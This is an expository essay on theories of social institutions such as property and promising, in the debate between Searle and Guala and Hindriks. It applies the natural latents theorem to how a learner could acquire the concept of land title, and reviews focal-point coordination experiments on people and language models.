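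Adopting a rule does give people a new option, though. In the original grazing game, each group can only graze or not graze. "Graze if the land lies north, stay off if it lies south" becomes an option only in a larger game that includes the riverbed. Guala and Hindriks suggest that Searle may have something like this in mind when he says that rules create the possibility of new activities. They deny that language plays a special part in it, even when elders declare a border. In his earlier work on constitutive rules, Hindriks was slightly more sympathetic to Searle's view. He agreed that Searle's distinction is linguistic, but argued that constitutive rules make apparent the underlying ways in which institutions enable and constrain people.

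Searle's own account of the upper level also faces a charge of circularity, from Smit and colleagues. If a squirrel pelt is money because people represent it as money, Searle must explain what they are representing it as. He explains money in terms of buying, selling and owning, but these are institutional notions too. Butchard and D'Amico, who defend Searle, reply that "money" marks one node in a network of practices and that people can grasp some nodes without the others. Smit and colleagues answer that the same question arises for every node.

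Searle could fairly naturally reply that a child learns what buying is by watching people hand over coins and walk away with bread. But he would then be conceding that patterns of behaviour and expectation give institutional words their content, which is close to what Hindriks and Guala believe.

Guala and Hindriks's theory requires people to be able to represent an equilibrium in symbols, and Searle asks in return whether these representations are themselves institutional facts. If the symbols belong to a language, and language is an institution, then their theory of institutions presupposes an institution. They could reply with Lewis that a language is itself a convention, which people can arrive at without already having words. They think that language is not a fundamental building block of institutions, but say a proper discussion would need a separate paper.

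### Land given out by law

Searle also attacks the rule of first occupation on historical grounds. He can't think of a community that allocated land this way, and he says the rule would suit seats on a bus better. The closest American case he can find is the Homestead Act of 1862, under which a settler who lived on a quarter section (160 acres), built a house there and farmed the land for five years became its owner. Searle sees no equilibrium here because the federal government created, imposed and enforced the principle. Families also cheated by having several members apply for adjacent quarter sections, which gave them one large farm although Congress had intended small ones. Before the federal law, Searle adds, whites simply stole land from Native Americans. He asks whether that is supposed to be a Nash equilibrium as well.

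Hindriks and Guala can accept that governments sometimes create ownership rules. Guala's example of a rule introduced by decree is Sweden's 1967 switch from driving on the left to driving on the right. The government announced the change and backed it with credible sanctions, so drivers could see that the game was now different. Each driver then kept to the new rule because the others did. The Homestead Act could have worked in the same way, with Congress choosing the rule and the rule lasting because settlers, buyers, sheriffs and judges each had reason to go along with it while the rest did.

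If a statute needs enforcement, someone has to explain why officials enforce it, and "because the law requires it" only postpones the question. An equilibrium theorist at least has a form of answer, since a judge who ignored the Act could expect other officials to overrule her. But nobody in this debate has shown that the conduct of all these people was an equilibrium. Searle says he has no idea how one would establish this for the several billion people who now live with private property, and this seems a fair complaint about the evidence.

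The cheating helps Searle less than he thinks. A family that filed several claims to get a bigger farm violated the purpose of the law, but it still relied on the rule that others would respect its titles. The theft of Native American land is a better example for him, but it falls outside the property game, which assumes that each side would rather give way than fight. Settlers backed by an army often did not, so no rule of ownership held between them and the people they drove out, whatever rules each group had internally.

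Hindriks and Guala accept the bus comparison. They see simple rules of precedence as continuous with sophisticated institutions such as property, marriage and money, and say most of their commentators do too. The differences still matter to anyone trying to learn the rule, because a passenger can see whether a seat is taken, but someone riding past a homestead in 1870 could not have seen whether the farmer had been there for five years.

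### Promises that other people break

Searle argues that promising differs from conventions such as driving on the right. Legal enforcement aside, my only reason for driving on the right is that everyone else does, but it is plainly false that my only reason for keeping my promises is that everyone else keeps theirs. Searle says that, for all he knows, most people break most of their promises, and he is still obliged to keep his own. In his view, by promising, a person intentionally creates a reason for action that doesn't depend on what he wants later, and equilibria have nothing to do with it.

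This objection does not distinguish the practice of promising from a particular promise. Searle agrees with Kant that the institution would disappear if everybody always broke their promises. So he accepts that promising needs at least some support from people's conduct. An equilibrium theorist can say that the general practice depends on what others do and expect, and that within the practice, a promise I make on Tuesday binds me on Wednesday whether or not my neighbour kept his word that morning.

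But the original rules-in-equilibrium account seems to limit how much promise-breaking the practice can survive. If most people break a rule most of the time, the rule isn't in equilibrium, so it is hard to see how it could be an institution. Hindriks has since dealt with this problem in a series of three papers by changing how rules and equilibria fit together.

In the last of them, Hindriks mainly criticizes a proposal by the philosopher Philip Pettit, who applies each kind of theory to different situations. On Pettit's view, people ordinarily follow custom without thinking about their interests, and self-interest takes over when the custom goes too far against those interests. Hindriks objects that the two motives often work together. A man who is tempted to cheat may hold back partly because it is wrong and partly because he might get caught, and neither reason has to be enough on its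 own. Hindriks therefore includes both motives in one theory, in which sanctions can motivate people, and so can the rule itself if they regard it as legitimate.

In this theory, an institution is a rule that governs a social practice, and people need not comply with it. It is enough that many people expect others to believe that the rule obliges everyone, and are more inclined to comply because of this expectation, the threat of sanctions or their own belief in the rule. If guests are supposed to bring wine to a dinner party, and many feel that they should but few do, Hindriks calls the rule a weak institution. It would be a strong one if guests went well out of their way to find a bottle. A speed limit is also weak if everyone exceeds it, even if they would drive faster without it.

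On these terms, a society could still have promising even if most people broke most of their promises, provided that people thought others regarded promises as binding. This answers Searle's point about other people's behaviour but not his point about reasons. Suppose I could break a promise without damaging my reputation or feeling guilty. Searle holds that I would still have a reason to keep it. If an obligation is only the prospect of such consequences, I would have no reason to.

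An economist might reply that she is trying to explain why people keep promises, not to tell them whether they should. *On defining institutions* (Hodgson 2015), another comment on the same paper, separates defining institutions from understanding or analysing them. Given that distinction, the objection about promises seems good against the claim that equilibrium defines obligation, but weak against the claim that equilibrium explains why a practice survives.

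### Driving on the right

Searle finds it suspicious that equilibrium theorists' favourite example is traffic. Driving on the right is an equilibrium, and American law requires it, but he says it doesn't create rights and duties the way property, marriage and government do. He adds Hume's example of two men rowing a boat. They coordinate their strokes, presumably in equilibrium, but nobody would say they have founded an institution. Searle concludes that equilibria are not sufficient for institutions. He also accuses Hindriks and Guala of confusing normativity with obligation, since all rules are normative but not all rules create obligations.

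Part of the disagreement is over the word "institution". Hindriks and Guala say they are not committed to saving the commonsense notion of an institution, so they can count the rule of the road as one even if that sounds odd. Sugden, whose work on conventions they class with the equilibrium theories, likewise defends his approach as suitable for explaining conventions. Searle says it doesn't matter whether we call driving on the right an "institution", as long as we see how it differs from property.

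Traffic involves obligations too, so the difference can't be that it lacks them. A driver who wanders onto the wrong side of the road wrongs the people coming towards her, and they will be angry even if nobody is hurt. Guala explains why a coordination rule would acquire this force even when nobody has a reason to break it. Real people misread signals, make mistakes and are sometimes unsure of the payoffs, so an extra disincentive to break the rule makes them more attentive.

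A better candidate is an owner's control over other people's duties. If Ann invites Ben to graze on her land, his duty to stay off lapses. If she sells the land, he owes that duty to the new owner. A driver, by contrast, can't release oncoming traffic from keeping right. Searle's objection therefore points to a real gap in the two-player game. Guala and Hindriks propose adding transfer to the status rule, which names this control but doesn't yet put it into the game. To include it, the game would need to make Ben's strategy depend on a signal that Ann controls, such as a wave or a signature. There is no obvious reason why such a strategy couldn't be part of an equilibrium, but their property game has no such signal, so this part of the analysis still needs to be done.

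### Money and titles with no physical object

Barry Smith, a philosopher who studies what kinds of things exist, found a problem in Searle's formula "X counts as Y in context C" that affects both accounts. In Smith and Searle's *The Construction of Social Reality* (2003), an exchange named after Searle's book, Smith asks what the X is when the money is in a bank account. Searle had written that it could be a blip on a computer disk. Smith objects that nobody can buy anything with a blip. He says the blip is a record of the money, and Searle has confused the record with the thing recorded.

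Smith thinks the same of deeds and debts. A deed only records the owner's title, and an IOU only records the debt. Many debts have no paper record. In those cases the X isn't a memory in the brains of the people involved either, because wiping out the memories wouldn't settle the debt.

His most elaborate example is a Dutch painting found in the cellars of a family in Genoa, the Luccas. After a ten-year investigation, they receive documents certifying that the painting is theirs. The documents trace their ownership to a meeting in Amsterdam a century ago between the owner at the time and representatives of the family. If that is correct, the Luccas also owned the painting for the ninety years before it was found, when there were no documents.

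Searle conceded the point about the bank. He wrote that magnetic traces and credit cards are, strictly speaking, representations of money rather than money itself. But he denied that this damaged his theory, because he had never meant that the X must go on existing. A spoken promise, for example, creates an obligation that lasts for days after the sound has ended. A corporation, once created, may have no physical realization and consist only of a set of powers and duties. He said the formula was a useful mnemonic that he could do without.

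This is a good answer for promises and for the Luccas, since in both cases some event created the status. Searle's answer about the border of Colorado is weaker. Smith describes the border as an abstract line that corresponds to nothing on the ground, and Searle replied that it is a brute phenomenon, like the edge of a physical object. But unlike the edge of a table, where the wood stops, the border need not mark a place where anything physical stops.

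Equilibrium theorists have an easier time explaining bank money. They need a signal, but it doesn't have to be the thing that people are coordinating about. A bank pays out when its ledger shows a balance, and customers and shops expect it to, so nobody has to find a physical object that is the money. The Luccas are harder to explain because there was no record of the family's ownership for ninety years, so nobody adjusted their behaviour to it.

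Each side can deal with the painting by separating the general rule from the particular fact. Throughout those ninety years, people accepted, or acted on, a rule about how paintings change hands. That rule, together with what happened in the room in Amsterdam, made the painting the Luccas' whether or not anyone knew. Records are evidence of who owns something, and often the only evidence, but they don't make someone the owner unless the general rule gives them that effect, as it would in a country where the law treats the land register as conclusive.

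### When everyone is mistaken

If a record is only evidence, it can be wrong, and so can everybody who relies on it. Smith imagines that he has killed the owner of a house, buried her in the cellar and altered the registration documents, so that everyone believes the house is his. He says that he would then count as the owner without being the owner.

A milder version of this case needs no living wrongdoer. Suppose the law of Ann's valley requires the true owner's signature on a deed, and someone who has since died forged the signature on Ann's. The parcel belongs to Clara, who inherited it without knowing, but Ann, Ben, Clara and the registrar all think it's Ann's.

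This seems to count against Searle's view that institutional facts exist only insofar as people represent them as existing, because nobody represents Clara as the owner. It seems to count equally against Hindriks and Guala's view. Everybody keeps off the land for Ann's sake and nobody would gain by doing anything else, so the equilibrium appears to make Ann the owner.

Searle replied to Smith that people have preferred criteria, which prevail over what they happen to do. A counterfeit dollar that everyone accepts is still counterfeit, because Americans count as dollars only the notes that meet certain conditions, and this one doesn't. Likewise, the valley accepts a rule under which land passes by a genuine signature, and Clara owns the parcel because of that rule and a fact about ink that nobody knows. Who owns it still depends on people, since they could have had another rule, but not on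 what they think about this parcel. The answer works, but Searle can no longer say without qualification that an institutional fact exists only if people represent it as existing. People have to accept the general rule, but they may all be unaware of the particular fact.

Hindriks and Guala can similarly say that the neighbours follow the rule "keep off land that someone holds under a genuine deed" and are wrong about whether this deed is genuine. But players in a game can respond only to the signals they receive, and the neighbours received a deed that looked genuine. Their behaviour fits the rule "keep off land that someone holds under a convincing deed" equally well. The two rules lead to different actions only if somebody discovers the forgery. If the neighbours would then start asking Clara for permission, and a court would give her the land, the rule was about genuine deeds all along.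 So equilibrium theorists can allow for universal error, but only by counting what people would do in circumstances that may never arise. This is reasonable, because strategies in game theory normally cover such circumstances.

It is much harder for everyone to be wrong about the general rule. If the whole valley accepted and acted on a rule that the register is conclusive, and no higher authority had set a different one, it is hard to see what could make the rule false. The answer is less clear when there is more than one candidate for the higher authority. Smith's example is territory that India counts as Indian and China counts as Chinese. He asks which context has priority, and whether its priority is a further institutional fact that needs a context of its own. Searle replied that he was describing the logical structure of such disputes, and that settling them is a job for judges and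 lawyers, and in the end perhaps for armies. That is a fair philosophical reply, but it means that finding out where India ends takes something other than a theory of institutions.

### What someone who saw only behaviour would learn

Suppose a newcomer to the valley, human or machine, can watch everything people do but understands nothing they say or write. On Searle's account, the newcomer could learn to predict accurately who grazes where and who gets chased off, but would never arrive at the idea that Ann has a right to her land. The newcomer would probably make mistakes wherever use and ownership differ. For example, if Ann rented the parcel to Ben, Ben would look like the owner.

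On Hindriks and Guala's account, the newcomer lacks only a word. Ben's tenancy would eventually show in his behaviour, because he hands Ann something every month and leaves when the lease ends. The newcomer could still miss a rule that most people break, such as the one about bringing wine, just as they would miss the ban on littering.

Smith describes a real boundary that would have misled such an observer. The Berlin Wall counted as the border of West Berlin for almost every purpose, but the official border lay some metres away. The strip between them belonged to East Germany and could be reached only from the western side. Someone who mapped the border by where people stopped would presumably have drawn it along the Wall.

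No amount of observed behaviour would settle the dispute between Searle and the broader incentive theories. If Ben keeps his sheep off Ann's empty field at night, when nobody could catch him, Searle can say that Ben recognizes an obligation, and Smit and colleagues can say that Ben has a moral belief. Only a narrow theory, on which people respond to nothing but fines and fights, would predict that Ben grazes his sheep there.

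For Clara's parcel, both accounts predict that the newcomer would conclude, as everyone else does, that the land is Ann's. To learn that a convincing deed is not enough, the newcomer would have to see somebody expose a forgery and see who then had to leave.

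## Formal conditions for learning a conventional boundary

A newcomer to Ann's valley could learn to predict everything the villagers do and still have a different idea of what makes a parcel hers. This is an example of a problem W. V. O. Quine made famous, that two theories can agree on every prediction and have completely different internal structures. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) considers two learners who make the same predictions about part of the world but may explain it with different concepts, and proves a theorem about when one learner's concept must be recoverable from the other's.

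### Mediation and redundancy

Each learner has a probabilistic model of at least two things it can observe, X₁ and X₂. The model also contains a latent variable Λ, a hidden quantity that the learner uses to explain its observations. For example, if someone keeps rolling a loaded die, the rolls are observations and the die's bias is a latent variable.

A latent variable mediates between X₁ and X₂ if they are independent once you know its value:

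P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

The first 500 rolls of the die help you predict the next 500 only because they are evidence about the bias. If you already know the bias, they don't help.

A latent variable is redundant if you can work it out from either observation alone, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a bike's colour in a picture, which you can identify from any small patch of the bike.

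A natural latent is both a mediator and redundant. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is, at least approximately, a natural latent. It is redundant because you can measure it in any sizeable chunk of the gas, and it is a mediator because, once you know it, learning the detailed state of one chunk doesn't help you predict the state of a distant one.

### Why a mediator determines anything redundant

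Suppose that Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and that another variable R is redundant. When Λ is fixed, X₁ and X₂ are independent, but computing R from either one always gives the same answer. Independent quantities can't always match if they vary, just as two separate coins can't always land the same way up unless both are certain to land on the same side. So R doesn't vary while Λ is fixed, and Λ therefore determines R.

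Suppose the villagers' concept is a natural latent and the newcomer's concept is any mediator. Because the villagers' concept is redundant, the newcomer's concept determines it, though the newcomer's concept may also contain extra detail. If both concepts are natural latents, each determines the other, so they carry the same information.

Conversely, natural latents are the only concepts that guarantee translation, unless we assume more about the newcomer. The newcomer could use X₁ as a latent variable, which satisfies the definition because X₁ and X₂ are independent once you know X₁. The newcomer could equally use X₂. If the villagers' concept is to be recoverable from whatever concept the newcomer has, it must therefore be recoverable from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is what redundancy means. Concepts that lack this property may still translate in practice, if the newcomer happens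 to have a suitable latent variable.

Exact natural latents are uncommon, so Wentworth and Lorell allow for errors and measure them in bits. One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. The uncertainty left about R when you know Λ is at most the mediation error plus the two redundancy errors. In their example, Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first, nearly all of it from coins that are close to fair. Knowing the bias must therefore also leave at most 0.058 bits. (A simpler version of the bound, which counts the larger redundancy error twice, gives 0.12.)

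### What the theorem assumes

The most demanding assumption is that the learners agree on the observations. They must assign the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂, such as Ben using a parcel that the register lists as Ann's, though they may disagree about other things. Learners who have seen the same valley can still fail this condition, for example if one of them has never opened the register or visits only in summer, when tenants have taken their flocks elsewhere.

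They must also divide what they see into the same X₁ and X₂. For a gas, this means picking two regions of space. For title to land, one of the observations is "whose name is in the register", but a camera records only marks on paper. Someone who can read the entry as a name, match it to a person and recognize the book as a land register already understands a good deal about the institution. Searle's dog, which can't see a touchdown, would not meet the theorem's starting conditions, but a system that has learned from human language might.

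Finally, each learner's latent variables must explain all of the dependence between the two observations, at least approximately. The theorem is about idealized Bayesian learners who already have such models, so it doesn't guarantee that any actual training method will produce one. It also doesn't guarantee that a natural latent exists. For instance, three flips of a biased coin don't have a good one, because no single flip reveals the bias. Wentworth and Lorell note that even where natural latents exist, people who want to communicate still have to find out which words refer to which latents.

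### Title as a worked example

Wentworth and Lorell don't discuss property, so this example and its numbers are this reference's own. Suppose each parcel belongs to either Ann or Ben, with equal probability. X₁ is who occupies the parcel and X₂ is whose name is in the register. For now, the register is always right.

Title then mediates exactly between the register and occupation. Once you know the owner, you know the register entry, so seeing who occupies the parcel can't tell you anything more about the entry. You can also recover title from the register. The remaining question is how well you can recover title from occupation.

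If the occupier is the owner in 97% of cases, occupation leaves

−0.97 log₂ 0.97 − 0.03 log₂ 0.03 ≈ 0.19 bits

of uncertainty about title, compared with 1 bit before you looked. Title is approximately a natural latent. Any newcomer who agrees with the villagers about the observations, and whose concept explains them, can recover title to within 0.19 bits.

If the owners rent a third of the parcels to the other person, the same formula, with 2/3 and 1/3 in place of 0.97 and 0.03, gives 0.92 bits. We can then infer almost nothing about title from occupation, and the guarantee is nearly useless.

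A newcomer might have only the concept "the person who uses this land". When Ann uses a parcel, the newcomer and the villagers both expect to find her name in the register two times in three. They agree on every probability, so nothing they find at the parcels or in the register will expose a mistake. But a newcomer who has to name owners using this concept will be wrong about one parcel in three. Although anyone can look in the register, predicting the valley well does not guarantee that a learner has the concept of title.

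Membership would probably do worse than title on this test. A foreigner who has lived in a town for thirty years works, shops and pays taxes much as the citizens do, and may differ visibly only at elections and passport control. Jurisdiction over a place usually does better, because a street has many clues to which state governs it, such as police uniforms, number plates and road signs.

### Rent, sales and lawsuits

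The newcomer can do better by watching more than occupation. Let X₁ include everything visible at the parcel. If every tenant pays rent and the newcomer sees every payment, the person who receives the rent is the owner, and where nobody pays rent the occupier is. Redundancy is then exact. It survives some gaps in the evidence as well:

| What the newcomer sees at the parcel | Uncertainty left about title |
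|---|---|
| Occupation, with 3% of occupiers not the owner | 0.19 bits |
| Occupation, with a third of parcels let | 0.92 bits |
| The same, plus 90% of tenancies' rent payments | 0.19 bits |
| The same, plus all rent payments | 0 bits |

The third row assumes that the newcomer sees none of the payments on one let parcel in ten. No rent appears on 70% of all parcels, and the occupier owns about 95% of these.

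Lawsuits are much less useful for this purpose, because there are so few of them. A judgment may settle who owns the disputed parcel, but if only one typical parcel in 100 goes to court, the average uncertainty falls from 0.92 to 0.91 bits. Sales are in between. A newcomer who sees Ben pay Ann the price of a field learns that it is now Ben's, but a buyer who pays in monthly instalments looks very much like a tenant, and the newcomer may have to read the contract to tell them apart.

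More evidence can also break mediation. Suppose the register lists tenants as well as owners. If you know that Ann owns a parcel, you still don't know whether she has rented it out, and you could find out from either the rent payments or the register. The two observations therefore remain dependent given title, by 0.92 bits. A larger concept, "who owns the parcel and who rents it", easily fixes this, because both observations determine it and it accounts for everything they share. The newcomer would then learn title as part of the larger concept. A lawsuit creates a similar dependence if the court both evicts the occupier and corrects the register. In that case, the learner can include the judgment in the larger concept.

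Forgery is harder to repair. Suppose that forged deeds have deceived everyone about 3% of the parcels, as happened with Clara's. The occupier and the register entry now both indicate the wrong legal owner for those parcels. Each leaves 0.19 bits of uncertainty about the legal owner, but the legal owner no longer mediates between them. Even if you knew that a parcel was really Clara's, you would be unsure whether the register listed her, and seeing who was using the land would settle it. The apparent owner, the person everyone believes the land belongs to, accounts for the agreement between the two observations and is an exact natural latent. So the theorem guarantees that the newcomer and the villagers can agree on who seems to own the land, but not that they can agree on who legally owns it.

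A looser definition of redundancy doesn't help. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, a post from August 2025, considers latent variables that neither of two observations determines, though each observation reveals as much about them as both together. A reader gave the example of temperature, when it affects both whether your mirror fogs and whether you have goosebumps. Either sign may tell you as much about the temperature as both would, without telling you exactly what it is. The post's main claim is that in such cases you can also work out a cruder variable from either sign, here roughly whether the temperature is one at which the mirror fogs. The original proof failed, but a computer-checked proof followed in August 2026. It allows the errors to grow by a large constant factor, so they could easily exceed the one bit of information in a question like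 Ann or Ben.

In the valley with forged deeds, the pair "apparent owner and legal owner" is like the temperature. Either occupation or the register alone gives as much information about the pair as both together. The cruder variable is again the apparent owner, which leaves out Clara.

More of these two observations would not correct her, because in a valley with no forgeries the occupier and the register entry would match just as they do here. Only another kind of evidence, such as a forgery trial, could distinguish the two valleys.

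### The rule and the record

The general rule of title is a better candidate for a natural latent than title to a particular parcel. If we divide a valley of 1,000 parcels into an eastern and a western half, each half provides plenty of evidence about the rule. Once we know the rule, eastern transactions don't help us predict western ones, unless something else links them, such as a family with land on both sides. Wentworth and Lorell similarly treat 1,000 rolls of a die as two batches of 500. They recommend grouping observations because their error bound gets worse as the number of separate observations grows.

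The parts of the rule that often apply are therefore learnable from any large sample, but the parts that rarely apply may not be. If only one owner in a generation dies without heirs, the rule for that case will appear in only one half of the valley.

General rules don't specify who owns which parcel. Suppose each of the 1,000 parcels is equally likely to belong to any of 500 people, independently of the others. Identifying one owner takes log₂ 500 ≈ 8.97 bits, so identifying all of them takes about 8,970 bits, or a little over a kilobyte. That isn't much data, but a system couldn't infer any of it from treatises on land law. Learning half the register wouldn't help it predict the other half either, because the assignments are independent.

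Real holdings have more pattern than this. If one landlord owned each parcel with probability one half, and the other 499 people were equally likely to own the rest, the total would fall to about 5,480 bits. The newcomer could guess "the landlord" and be right about half the time. But the landlord's large overall share is a poor reason to treat a particular parcel as the landlord's, and the guess would be wrong most often for smallholders.

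Each sale also makes the record out of date without changing the rule. In the even valley, a sale adds about 19 bits, roughly ten to identify the parcel and nine to identify the buyer. A newcomer who memorized the whole register on Monday would lack those bits after a sale on Tuesday. The redundancy of a particular fact depends on how many local traces the sale leaves, and a recent private sale may have left only one.

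### Punishments that nobody sees

Equilibrium behaviour doesn't fully reveal what sustains it. A newcomer who knows the payoffs of the property game and sees Ben stay off Ann's empty field can infer that something makes moving in worse for him than staying out. But the newcomer can't tell whether the deterrent is a small fine, a beating from Ann's brothers or Ben's own belief that trespass is wrong.

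The more effective a punishment is, the less often anyone has to carry it out. Suppose people trespass in one encounter out of 1,000, and the neighbours visibly punish half of the trespassers. A newcomer who watches 1,000 encounters has a 61% chance of seeing no punishment at all. If nobody ever trespasses, the newcomer cannot learn from watching whether the brothers would beat a trespasser, or whether nobody would do anything and people have just always kept off. Both hypotheses give the same probability to everything the newcomer sees, so by Bayes' rule the newcomer's odds between them never change, however many encounters there are.

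The theorem doesn't remove this difficulty, because it covers only latent variables that the observations determine. The observations in the valley don't determine what Ann's brothers would do, so two learners could agree on every observation and still disagree completely about the brothers.

This doesn't matter for predicting an ordinary day, but it does when something changes. If the brothers move to the city and Ben starts grazing Ann's field, fear of them was probably keeping him out. If he still keeps off, the reason probably wasn't fear, or at least not fear of them. It also matters to a newcomer whose actions would be the first of their kind, such as a machine that crosses fields at night, because there is no past response to learn from.

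A learner with access to language can find out about penalties that would never appear in a record of movements. A sign that threatens trespassers with prosecution describes an event that may never have happened in that field, and so do statutes and village gossip. However, a sign may also threaten a penalty that nobody would enforce.

### Which equilibrium people are playing

A newcomer can't work out the rule of ownership from people's interests, even with perfect knowledge of the payoffs. Suppose Ann and Ben can see three yes-or-no facts about each encounter: whether Ann arrived first, whether she is older, and whether the land lies north of the stream. These facts combine in eight ways, and a rule must give the land to one of the two in each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. All 256 are correlated equilibria of the property game, so the payoffs don't rule out any of them.

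Watching the villagers helps, because each encounter with a new combination of facts eliminates half of the remaining rules. But after seven combinations, two rules still remain, and they disagree about the eighth. With ten facts there would be 1,024 combinations, and no newcomer is likely to see them all.

The solution is to assume that the rule is simple. If it depends on only one of the ten facts, there are 20 candidates (give the land to the first to arrive, or to the second, and so on), and as few as five well-chosen encounters can identify the right one. But what looks simple depends on the observer, as the choice of the post office did for Schelling and his friends in San Antonio. A newcomer who finds different features salient may infer a different rule from the same encounters and get the next case wrong. Some experiments with learning agents therefore give them examples of the community's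 own play instead of leaving them to find an equilibrium themselves.

By Lewis's definition, nearly everyone conforms to a convention, so any large group of villagers displays it. This is encouraging because it is close to the redundancy that the theorem requires.

### Do concepts depend on the observer's goals?

The theorem applies to learners who already share their observations. It leaves open whether learners with different senses or purposes would attend to the same things. *The Plan*, Wentworth's 2025 research update, describes an approach to this question that he calls "territory-first". His example is a gas in a box. Each collision between molecules multiplies any uncertainty about their velocities, and even a superintelligence would start with some. Soon the only information left is about quantities that don't change, such as the total energy, the number of molecules and the size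 of the box. On this account, energy is a good summary of the gas because of how gases behave, whatever kind of mind is studying it.

One objection is that such summaries are useful only to someone with the right goals. Pressure matters to people because they care about pistons and weather, but it wouldn't help an observer who cared only about the position of one molecule. Wentworth answers that no other concept would help this observer more, because chaos destroys the information needed to predict the molecule's position much later. He accepts, however, that the natural summaries depend on what an observer can distinguish, so an observer with different senses might have different ones.

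Wentworth also replies that capable agents often don't know in advance what they will need. In a game that reveals its winning condition only near the end, a good player spends the early turns gathering resources and information that would be useful for almost any goal. Wentworth expects such agents to learn many natural abstractions and to pick up others when they need them. They can also build instruments, as people have built thermal cameras to detect infrared light they can't see. Wentworth and Lorell add that a system with limited capacity has reason to use natural latents, because a natural latent is the smallest variable that accounts for everything two observations have in common.

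This answer works less well for title than for temperature, because nothing like molecular chaos forces an observer of the valley to track ownership. A machine that only forecasts the height of the grass needs to know who grazes each parcel but has little need to know who owns it. A machine that may have to ask permission, buy land or lend against it needs the concept of title. If Wentworth is right, a general-purpose system would acquire that concept because it might face any of these tasks, but this is an expectation about how such systems learn, not part of the theorem.

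Some critics think current AI systems have similar concepts because they all learn from human photographs and text, and doubt that these systems are discovering the structure of nature. Even if the critics are right, this is a smaller problem for institutions than for physics. A system that works in the valley needs the villagers' concept of ownership, not one that any alien would share, and human text contains much of the evidence that villagers themselves use.

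But people can disagree about which evidence counts. De Soto's landholders in Egypt own their land according to their neighbours but can't prove it to a bank. A learner who studied how the neighbours treat one another would find one variable that explained their conduct, and a learner who studied loans and official records would find another. Each could be a natural latent over the observations it came from. The theorem doesn't determine which one a system should treat as title when a landholder asks it for a mortgage.

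## Experiments on salience and institutional concepts in people and language models

A newcomer who finds the hedge salient may put the next boundary in the wrong place if the villagers find the stream salient. Researchers can look for this kind of mismatch between people and language models by giving both the same lists of options and asking them to choose the same option as a partner they can't communicate with.

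### Measuring focal points in people

Schelling's evidence for focal points came from informal questions. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, were among the first to study focal points in controlled experiments. A companion paper, *Focal Points in Pure Coordination Games* (1994), used games in which the equilibria differ only in how the strategies are labelled. If two players win by naming the same colour, for example, the payoff is the same whether they match on red or blue, so any success beyond chance has to come from the labels.

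People may also match by accident, because they like the same things. Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010), in *Explaining Focal Points*, ran experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham that help to separate shared taste from coordination. They used three instructions:

- **Pick:** choose any option.
- **Guess:** say what a randomly assigned partner would choose.
- **Coordinate:** choose the same option as a partner who is trying to match you.

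They scored the answers with a coordination index, which is the probability that two people drawn at random from the group gave the same answer. If n people answer and m_j of them choose option j, the index is

CI = Σ m_j(m_j − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Suppose ten villagers each choose one of five landmarks as a boundary. Eight choose the stream and two choose the hedge, so CI = (8 × 7 + 2 × 1) / (10 × 9) ≈ 0.64. Matching is harder when there are more options, so researchers multiply CI by the number of options to get a normalized index, here 5 × 0.64 ≈ 3.2. People who choose at random score about 1 on average, and a group whose members all choose the same landmark out of five scores 5.

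In Amsterdam, people averaged 1.12 when they picked, 1.27 when they guessed and 1.85 when they coordinated. In Nottingham, they averaged 1.20, 1.98 and 2.18. Their private tastes hardly overlapped, so most of their success came from trying to match.

Bardsley and colleagues used the experiments to compare two theories of how people coordinate. In cognitive hierarchy theory, players start from what others would choose without much thought, and respond to that. In team reasoning, each player looks for the way of choosing that would work best for the pair if both used it. One experiment strongly supported team reasoning and the other supported cognitive hierarchy theory. The scores suggest that the two groups reasoned differently. The Nottingham participants did nearly as well by guessing as by coordinating, but the Amsterdam participants did much better by coordinating, so they were probably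 doing more than predicting one another's tastes. Bardsley and Ule (2017), in *Focal points revisited*, still thought that nobody had firmly established how people coordinate on focal points, so there is no settled theory to program into a machine built to match people.

### Language models on the same questions

In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave these questions, 14 from each city, to more than 20 language models. They ran each question 90 times, in three random orders of the options. Most of the models were open-weight ones from 2024 and 2025, so the scores are only a rough guide to current systems. The table gives the average normalized index for people and for the largest models in Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families. The "culture" columns give results for a prompt described below.

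| | People | Llama | Qwen | Llama, "culture" | Qwen, "culture" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Amsterdam, pick** | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 | 2.34 | 2.98 |
| **Amsterdam, guess** | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.00 |
| **Amsterdam, coordinate** | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 | 2.59 | 2.80 |
| **Nottingham, pick** | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 | 2.48 | 2.47 |
| **Nottingham, guess** | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 | 2.47 | 2.58 |
| **Nottingham, coordinate** | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 | 2.66 | 2.31 |

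With the plain instructions, both families matched or beat people almost everywhere. But their scores were already high when they only had to pick and rose little when they had to coordinate. Closely related models tend to give the same answers whether or not they are trying to, which raises the index without any reasoning about a partner. When Aharon and colleagues pooled seven models from three families (the third was OpenAI's GPT-oss), the pool did about as well as people in Amsterdam, but people in Nottingham were clearly better than the pool at guessing and coordinating.

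Some of the largest gaps between people and models were on questions where the obvious answer depends on ordinary human life. People who were trying to match each other overwhelmingly chose Saturday night from a list that also included Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. The models split between two answers. When the options were champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing as a prize, people chose money and scored 4.33, meaning two of them would match 87% of the time. The models most often chose chocolate and scored 2.71. Among the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, the year 2000 stood out for many people as the start of a millennium, while models frequently chose 1979 because it is the only prime number on the list.

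Aharon and colleagues ran two GPT-oss models at low, medium and high reasoning effort and found that more reasoning brought no clear gain and sometimes made performance worse. The larger model often wrote a long analysis and then chose the first option on the list, which is a poor way to match a partner who sees the list in a different order.

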